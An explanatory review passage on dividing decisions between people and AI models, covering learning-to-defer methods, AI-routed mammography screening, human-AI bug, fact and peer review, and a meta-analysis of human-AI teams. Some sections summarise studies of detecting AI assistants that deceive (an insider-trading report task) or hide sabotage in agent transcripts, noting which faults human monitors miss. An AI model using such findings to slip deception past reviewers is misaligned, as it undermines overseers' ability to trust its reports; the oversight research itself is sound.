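In an older method called rejection learning, a model hands off a case when it is unsure, regardless of who receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), proposed learning to defer, which also takes into account how well the next decision-maker is likely to do. The training data therefore include the person's answer to each case as well as the correct one. In their experiments, this could make the whole system more accurate and less biased, even when the people were inconsistent or biased.

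Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all errors count equally. For a case with features x, the model should hand over if

the highest probability of any answer, given x ≤ the probability that the person is right, given x

To learn this rule, they add "defer" to the list of answers the model can give. During training, the model has to give weight to the right answer in every case, and also to "defer" whenever the person got the case right. If s(y) is the model's weight on the right answer and s(defer) its weight on deferring, the penalty for each case is

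−log s(y) − m × log s(defer)

where m is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose claims of a certain kind are valid 70% of the time, and the clerk is right on 80% of them. The penalty is lowest when the model divides its weight in the proportions 70 to 30 to 80, which gives 0.39 to "valid", 0.17 to "invalid" and 0.44 to "defer". Since "defer" has the most weight, the clerk gets the claim.

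A simpler method is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person is right, then let whichever side looks more reliable decide. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this finds the same rule. But a small model trained on every case uses much of its capacity on cases the person would handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A line trained on all the cases fits neither group, but one trained to leave the larger group to the expert fits the smaller group well. In 200 simulations of this setup, a version of their method that ignores the cases the expert gets right beat the simpler method by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

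Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using real people's labels to simulate an average annotator who was right 95.2% of the time. Learning to defer reached 96.3%, with the model deciding about half of the pictures. The simpler method reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. However, they note that a well-tuned network of the type they used can reach 96.2% by itself. Their results show that training on both sides' errors helps when the model is limited, but not that the combination beats the best available model.

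Learning to defer can also fail in ways that a simple confidence threshold does not. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted the approach of Madras and colleagues to the photographs, the model learned never to defer. It had practically memorized the training photographs, so it seemed to make no errors on them, while the person still made some. Training a router on the model's own training data risks the same result.

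*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares learned rules for handing images to a person with a simpler rule that hands over those on which a classifier is most uncertain. The learned rules began by handing over images that the classifier got wrong, but their choices became much worse once they had handed over about 15% of images with one method and 40% with another. One method had learned a shortcut and handed over mostly positive images, regardless of how well the classifier did on them. Small changes to a learned rule's threshold sometimes made it hand over every image. An office should therefore test a learned rule at the share of cases it plans to hand over, and keep the rule only if it beats a simple uncertainty threshold.

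Routing can also make errors less fair. In Mozannar and Sontag's test with tweets, a classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by about 23 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points for a simulated moderator, but it rose to 45 when the more confident of the two decided each tweet. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. Checking the model and the moderator separately would not have revealed this, so the office has to compare error rates between groups after routing.

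All these methods need a record of the person's answers, ideally from the people who will receive the cases. Mozannar and Sontag reduced the number of answers needed by training a second model on the labels for 5,000 pictures to predict where the annotator would err on the other 50,000. An office that buys a finished model can't retrain it, but *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes how to add a deferral rule to such a model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard setup assumes the person's abilities never change. Under that assumption, a clerk who has learned the job since the office collected its data will get too few claims.

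### Designing a model for the cases it will receive

Sometimes the user decides which cases go to the model. A traveler might let an AI agent book holidays but never business trips, because the agent doesn't know the company's travel rules. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer should build a model for such a user. If nobody uses the agent for business trips, the developer can drop them from the training data and make the agent better at booking holidays.

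They illustrate this with an example in which the right action is a number, such as the most that a shopper should pay for something. The person can tell four kinds of case apart but can't see any differences within a kind. The model sees other facts and can't tell which kind it is dealing with. An ordinary model gives the best answer on average over all cases. A specialized model gives the best answer on average over kinds A, B and D, and ignores kind C, which the person always gets right. The table gives the mean squared error for each:

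| Kind of case | Person | Ordinary model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B | 272 | 78 | 14.2 |
| C | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| D | 272 | 70 | 3.6 |
| Average for all cases | 204 | 202 | 268 |
| Average if the person decides kind C | | 54.5 | 5.3 |

The specialized model is the worst of the three when it decides every case, but its error is only a tenth of the ordinary model's when the person handles kind C. A company that tested the two models without the person would therefore buy the wrong one.

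The specialized model is also riskier for users who don't know its weaknesses, because it gives terrible answers to cases of kind C. Greenwood and colleagues assume that people know which kinds of case the model handles better than they do, perhaps from experience, but a new user won't know this. The developer also has to predict which cases people will give the model, which depends on how good it is at each kind. Finding the best design can take an impractical amount of computation. In simulations, it often worked well to release a model, see which cases people gave it, retrain it for those cases and repeat, although this doesn't always find the best design.

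### How people respond to a router

Past data may not predict how people will behave once a router is in place. They might put in less effort when they see a confident prediction, or judge differently when they know they get only the doubtful cases. In their fact-checking experiment (last revised August 2026), Agarwal and colleagues measured such responses and then tested whether a router built on them worked.

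The participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web and earned more for correct answers. GPT-4o, which had no web access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw this probability.

The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability x. The AI alone calls a statement true if x is above 50% and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide the cases where V(x) is higher than the AI's chance of being right, and the AI should decide the rest.

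When the AI's probability was 50%, its answer was no better than a coin toss, but people with the AI were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI, even though they could have copied its answer. Nearly all the differences a router could use disappear in the overall averages, where people with the AI were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%.

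People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. This had only a small effect on their accuracy. The larger problem was that they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI's probability would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the earlier experiment, by contrast, mainly undervalued the model. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice more.

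In the second stage, 2,000 new participants worked under five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
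| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that the AI decided. The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and took less than half as much of people's time as showing them every prediction. People who were shown every prediction scored a point below the AI alone.

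Once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A probability close to 50% gives people little useful information. A formula that combined people's stated probabilities with the AI's would have reached about 75.3%, so pooling would have added little either. It makes sense for an office with a similar task to start with a router and add the model's predictions only if a test shows that they help.

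GPT-4o is now obsolete, so the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best router would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, to 86.7%. Showing people every prediction and letting them decide would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Many of Sol's apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 disagreements the researchers checked.

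### Routing in breast cancer screening

The largest medical tests of routing come from breast cancer screening, where many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most scans are normal, so a router could save radiologists much of this work.

An early example was CoDoC, which Google researchers presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses the confidence score of a finished diagnostic model and learns from past cases which scores mean a clinician should judge the case. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual readings by two radiologists, missed no more cancers and reduced radiologists' work by 66%. But these results were calculated from old cases, so they couldn't show how radiologists would behave with CoDoC in place.

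The Swedish MASAI trial tested a router in mammography screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for nearly 106,000 women. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to the usual reading by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist therefore still saw every mammogram. The AI also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

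The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the interval was an 18% increase, so the trial showed that the new arrangement was not much worse. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of this size could be due to chance.

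Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

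Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from these additional cancers. If screening had still found 5.0 per 1,000, the lower rate of interval cancers would have raised sensitivity only to about 76%. How much women benefit therefore depends on whether the additional cancers would have become dangerous. The organization's panel is optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

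The German PRAIM study was larger but gives weaker evidence about cause and effect, because the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The AI labeled more than half of the scans "normal" and could raise an alert for about 1.5%. Two radiologists still read every scan, so PRAIM did not use AI to decide who read what. A radiologist saw an alert only after judging the scan harmless, and could then reconsider.

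| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomized trial | Observational study |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women called back for more tests, with AI and without | 2.2% and 2.0%* | 3.7% and 3.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not yet known |
| Reduction in reading | 44% | 57%, but only in a later calculation |

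*From an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

PRAIM's figures for cancers and callbacks are estimates that correct for how the radiologists used the AI. Some preferred to read the scans labeled "normal" in the AI software and then switch to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the reported difference depends on the correction. Several checks supported it, but a randomized trial would not have needed it.

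The study also counted some of the cases in which only the radiologist or only the AI was right. Among the women screened with AI, alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that a radiologist had first judged harmless. Radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the AI had labeled "normal". However, radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those women had cancer. They caution that some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The AI had its largest effect on cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000.

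They then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans labeled "normal". The radiologists would have missed the 20 cancers they found in those scans, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and callbacks would have been 15% lower. This is promising, but if radiologists had really stopped reading those scans, a much higher share of the scans they read would have been suspicious, which might have changed how they judged them.

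Neither study had a group in which the AI decided everything, so neither can say how much the radiologists add to it.

A program that adopts MASAI's rule will also have to check the threshold whenever the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, the one in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. With either version, only one radiologist would have read the scans of more than half of the women with interval cancers under MASAI's rule.

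## Dividing the work of review

A radiologist reading a mammogram looks for anything suspicious, then decides whether it is worrying enough to call the woman back. People who check factual claims, computer code, research papers or the output of AI models do the same two jobs, looking for possible faults and deciding which are real.

A person and a model can share the work of looking for faults more easily than they can share most judgments. If each lists suspected bugs in a program, a programmer can merge the lists and check every entry, whereas if they reach different diagnoses, someone has to choose between them.

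Suppose a program contains 100 bugs (the numbers here are invented). A programmer finds 50 of them and a model finds 70, including 35 that the programmer also found, so together they find 85. The model also reports 60 bugs that don't exist. If the programmer checks the merged list, keeps 90% of the real bugs and throws out 80% of the false ones, the final list has about 77 real bugs and 12 false ones, compared with 70 and 60 on the model's own list. But if the programmer mistakenly throws out more than about 18% of the real bugs, the final list has fewer real bugs than the model found alone.

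McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported a result close to that break-even point in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they helped decide which reported bugs were real but added little to finding them.

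CriticGPT is long obsolete, but anyone who sets up a critic still faces the same trade-off. A critic that reports more suspicions finds more real faults but also raises more false alarms. How many it should report depends on how long each one takes to check. A test can settle a suspected bug in a minute, while checking a suspected gap in a mathematical argument can take an afternoon.

### Which faults each side misses

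The task determines whether people or AI models miss more faults. Shi and colleagues examined the questions on which committees of three people disagreed with Claude Sonnet. Some were about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it as unsafe, and others were about whether an AI assistant's report about insider trading was deceptive.

| | Robot tasks | Insider-trading reports |
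|---|---|---|
| Real faults that only people caught | 48 | 0 |
| Real faults that only Sonnet caught | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms that only people raised | 15 | 2 |
| False alarms that only Sonnet raised | 1 | 31 |

People were more suspicious than Sonnet of the robot tasks but less suspicious of the insider-trading reports, so the two call for different arrangements. If a house fire is much worse than an undone chore, the robot should refuse every task that either people or Sonnet flag. That rule catches all 50 dangers in the table and wrongly refuses 16 harmless tasks. For the insider-trading reports, Sonnet could flag the suspicious ones and people could review those flags. People would then correctly clear 31 honest reports and wrongly clear 4 deceptive ones.

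The robot figures come from only 11 people, who rated those tasks without help. The figures also depend on the model. When the researchers compared the same people with Google's Gemini, people alone caught 20 dangers and Gemini alone caught 8, while each raised about the same number of false alarms.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* sorts errors by the type of fault. In transcripts of AI agents at work, people were good at noticing social manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. On factual questions, people did well when a single search could give the answer, and the model when the answer required several linked facts.

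Shi and colleagues gave such patterns to a language model and used it to assign each question, based on its text, to a person or an AI model. Averaged over eight datasets, this division of work scored about 1 point below the AI model alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It gained about 5 points on a deception test and lost about 7 on questions about different cultures. Patterns from one set of questions may not hold for another, even when both sets look like the same kind of work.

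### Checking facts with the model's evidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both routing and assistance on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and asked raters whether each one was accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence.

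The fact-checking model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The raters, who were ordinary online workers, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

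That is about 30 more right answers for roughly 1,500 ratings, or about 50 ratings for each extra one. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which biases the result slightly in its favor. But many other thresholds also beat the model, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing this one.

The researchers then asked what to show the people who received the doubtful sentences. They ran ten experiments with different raters, about 72 in each. In one, raters saw nothing from the model, and in the other nine they saw different parts of its work. The table gives the main results for individual raters on the 280 sentences.

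| What raters saw | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

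Only the search results with quotes significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%, about 4 points above unaided raters. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped raters even more when the model was right, but misled them when it was wrong. The model was right on about 60% of these sentences, so a gain of 15 points on those is canceled by a loss of about 23 points on the rest.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been useful even when the model's verdict was wrong. For example, the model might find the right article but misread a date in it. A rater who sees only the quote can read the date correctly, while one who also sees a confident explanation may never look at the quote. Raw search results couldn't mislead raters in this way, but they didn't help either, which suggests that the useful part of the model's work was picking out the relevant passages.

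In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's fact-checking experiment, people saw the model's probability but none of its evidence. This may help explain why the probability added so little on doubtful statements.

In a larger round, majority votes from raters who saw the quotes brought the overall accuracy of the person–model combination to 91.3%. The two-point gain over unaided raters is hard to interpret because people who had practiced in earlier rounds could take part again. In a final round, practiced raters working unaided reached 90.3% with the same threshold, even though fewer of them voted on each sentence. Individual raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotes no longer helped the practiced raters, and seeing the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Anyone who adopts this kind of assistance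 should test it again once the raters have learned the job.

### Routing other kinds of review

Fact-checking suited routing well because the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and people did clearly better on the sentences it was unsure about. Neither condition holds for every kind of review.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers 1,886 questions from nine sources, including expert science questions, long documents and tests of deception. More than 420 people took part. The researchers set aside one source on which GPT-5-mini was almost perfect and tested their routers on 952 of the remaining questions. The model answered 68.9% of these correctly, and people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. The correction opportunity was 8.9%, but the best router raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%.

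A gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether the router helped. The routers sent 93% to 99% of the questions to the model because people were much less accurate on average. On the deception tests, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

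Shi and colleagues looked for tasks where people could contribute more. They collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets relevant to AI safety, and 416 people gave 35,613 judgments. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, which is the gap between Sonnet's accuracy of 65.3% and the oracle ceiling of 78.0%. Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. The ceiling is higher than it would be in much everyday work because the researchers kept only datasets on which a trial model scored below 70%.

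They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. For each combination, they reported the result of whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which favors routing. The average result was still 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

That average counts small datasets as heavily as large ones and compares each router with whichever side was better on that dataset. Someone who had to choose one arrangement for all the work would see a slightly better result. On the full set of 3,163 test questions, Sonnet alone was right on 67.0%. Choosing between the three people and Sonnet according to whether the people agreed more with one another or Sonnet's five answers agreed more raised this to 67.9%, a statistically significant gain. But the ceiling was 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth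 of the possible gain.

Many of the missed corrections involved errors that the model made every time. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, so the rule kept that answer even though the people were right. In the datasets on deception and unsafe actions, about 59% of people's useful corrections were missed by all three routing methods, compared with only 3% or 4% in the other datasets. A router fitted for Gemini never chose people, so it missed all 418 of their corrections.

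Sometimes the model's answer was a better guide than its confidence to whether it was wrong. In one dataset, judges had to mark each of several statements about a culture as true or false. Among the questions where people and Sonnet disagreed, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked more than one statement true. When it had marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. Sending people only the questions where Sonnet marked more than one statement true would have corrected 73 more answers than it made wrong, a gain of about 6 points.

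The researchers found this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new questions. The pattern also reflects a quirk of the dataset, in which 93% of the questions have exactly one true statement. Telling Sonnet this might fix many of the same errors for less money than hiring people. Still, the example shows why it's worth reading the disagreements before building a more elaborate router.

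### Splitting a task into subtasks

A person who can't judge a whole case may still be able to judge part of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence level. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the rest. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

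The researchers tried this on questions where the model was least confident. The change in accuracy varied enormously:

| Kind of question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Long documents | +25 points |
| Very difficult academic questions | +18 points |
| Facts that require web searches | +10 points |
| Deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 points |

The test used only 122 questions from eight datasets, or about 15 each, so a 10-point change on one dataset may come from one or two questions. Even the largest changes depend on a handful. The model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks on long documents, so most of the gain there probably came from the model's own answers.

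The failure on deception is more informative. In one case, people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation with a user about gardening. The model split this task into questions about gardening advice. None concerned the assistant's behavior, so good answers could not establish whether it was suspicious.

Splitting a review task works best when the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole. A sentence with three factual claims is accurate only if all three are true, so reviewers can check each claim separately. Manipulation, however, may be visible only in how a conversation develops, and checking each message separately can miss it. Even when a task divides neatly, errors accumulate. If a final answer needs nine correct subtasks, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all nine are right only 63% of the time.

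Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model's output included the overall objective and how each subtask served it. But on the questions about culture, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the person to answer. People therefore mostly reviewed Gemini's answers, although the method was meant to give them the uncertain parts.

### When people repeat the model's errors

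Besides subtasks from Gemini, Shi and colleagues tried showing people three possible answers from Sonnet. Each answer came with a short argument, and the order was random, so people couldn't simply pick the model's favorite from the top. Neither method changed overall accuracy much, but both changed which questions people got right:

| | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
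|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | About 76% |
| With three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | About 84% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | About 78% |
| With subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | About 89% |

With either method, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors, although the first column shows a small gain from the subtasks and almost no change from the three answers. With the three answers, the correction opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% of all questions. Because no router can recover corrections that people no longer make, the oracle ceiling also fell, from 78% to about 72%.

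In one example, a user had asked an AI assistant whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and people had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. Both made the same four points, but one ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user and all three unaided raters preferred that reply. Sonnet generated an argument that the mention of a movie seemed out of place, and Gemini's subtasks treated it as a mistake. All six people who saw either model's work chose the other reply. The raters couldn't check the objection because they couldn't see the earlier conversation, and a reasonable-sounding argument was enough to change their minds.

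Offering several answers didn't protect people either. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one deception test and 16% on the questions about users' preferences.

The effects differed greatly by task. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, where unaided people did badly and the models did well. On factual questions that required web searches, the three answers lowered accuracy by 26 points. The model that wrote them couldn't search the web, so people probably received bad advice on questions they could have looked up. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a model with search would do, but it illustrates the risk of giving people a tool that lacks the information they need.

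The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers collected the aided and unaided judgments in separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The raters were also online workers without special training in the tasks. An experienced safety auditor might be harder to sway, and would probably correct more of the model's errors when working alone.

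Even so, the fall in corrections agrees with the results of Jain and colleagues, who did compare separate groups of raters at the same time. In both studies, when the model was wrong, people did worse after seeing its conclusion and reasons. Shi and colleagues suggest trying their tasks with evidence but no verdict, or asking people for a judgment before they see any advice.

### Reviewing research papers

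ICLR, a large machine learning conference, used the second of these approaches in its 2025 peer review, with the person judging first. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which an AI system commented on more than 20,000 of the conference's reviews. Reviewers first submitted a complete review. About an hour later, some received comments from the system, visible only to them and the program chairs, and could revise the review or ignore the comments.

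The system looked for vague criticism, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone in reviews, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a follow-up based on surveys and interviews with the reviewers. To qualify, these specialists needed at least one paper at a leading conference or journal. In the trial, 27% of reviewers who received comments updated their reviews, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found the updated reviews more informative.

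Here the model looks for faults in the review rather than in the paper, and the reviewer decides which comments to accept. The reviewer writes down a first opinion before seeing the comments, so the model can't influence it. But a clearer review may not be more accurate. The comments weren't used in acceptance decisions, and the trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved to be accepted, so it can't show whether the conference made better choices.

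A conference could also ask people to judge only some aspects of a paper. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), a language model scores each paper on ten criteria, such as novelty, theoretical validity and experimental design. A rule then picks a few criteria for a person to score, and a statistical model predicts the paper's final rating from all the available scores.

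The rule has to work out where a person's score would improve the prediction most. If the final rating is a weighted sum of the scores, the value of asking about a single criterion is

value = b² × v

Here v is the variance in the person's score that the model's scores can't predict, and b is how much the final rating changes for each point of that unpredicted part. Suppose three criteria have these invented values:

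| Criterion | Unpredicted variance (v) | Effect on rating (b) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.01 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Novelty | 0.04 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Quality of figures | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The model is worst at predicting what people think of the figures, but the figures hardly affect the rating, so a person's time is better spent on novelty. A rule that assigned people to the criterion on which they disagree most with the model would choose the figures. When a person can score several criteria, the rule for choosing them also has to avoid collecting the same information twice. It can add one criterion at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the prediction given those already chosen. With only ten criteria, a computer can also try every combination.

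On about 3,400 ICLR papers, the method predicted the final ratings about as well as full human review did, using only 20% to 30% of the human information. It also did much better than the language model alone.

The savings would probably be smaller at a real conference. A language model extracted the scores for individual criteria from reviews that people had already written. A reviewer who scores only three of ten criteria, including novelty and experimental design, must still read most of the paper, so this doesn't save 70% of the time. The final rating was also the average of the reviewers' own scores, so the method predicts what reviewers would say, including any mistakes they share, and can't show whether they are right about the paper.

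### Judging research proposals

A choice of which research to do is harder to check than code or facts, because the results may take years to arrive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model had to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

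Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers felt strongly about. Partners persuading each other can't easily explain the increase, because each researcher was compared with people who had not joined the same discussion. Some of the early disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal.

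Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which brought estimated agreement to 77%. The researchers' lead over models therefore applies only to cases where at least one expert saw a clear difference. The 77% also comes from an unusual calculation, which takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other pair. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

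A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers could discuss and revise their scores, while each model judged alone. A reasonable next test would be to let several models debate a proposal before choosing. The answer key consists of researchers' opinions, so it favors judges who share the field's blind spots.

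Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, where its choices matched the researchers' 69% of the time. If those 74 are part of the same 92, it matched them on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight in such pairs to how closely a proposal answers the question. A human adviser might care more about whether the experiment would work.

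Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models, and Fable 5's 60% may have been partly luck. For now, when two researchers disagree about a proposal, a conversation or a third researcher is a better way to settle the disagreement than a model's vote.

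## When keeping a person in the loop makes outcomes worse

Once a model is more accurate than the person checking its answers, the person's changes can introduce more errors than they remove. This can happen even though having a person approve or change each answer seems like a safe way to use the model.

### What happens on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted all 370 results to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative g means the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

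| Results included | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The overall loss is small by the usual conventions. Compared with people alone, the combinations did much better (g = 0.64).

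Only 34 of the results came from tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance. Still, the difference between creating content and making decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

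Whether people or AI did better alone mattered most. One research team tested several tasks with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when to overrule a model that is better at it.

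The design of the experiments may also explain part of the pattern. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is more accurate than the AI only has to do better than they would have done unaided, but a less accurate person has to improve on the AI's better judgment. The review therefore mainly provides evidence about assistance, and little about pooling or routing. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, and their small average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

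According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version objected that people are kept involved in high-stakes fields to guard against rare, serious errors, and that average performance doesn't show whether they prevent those errors. The reviewer also suspected that researchers tend to choose tasks that AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted that a person can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and added a warning that the tasks in their review may not be typical of real work.

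### Newer evidence

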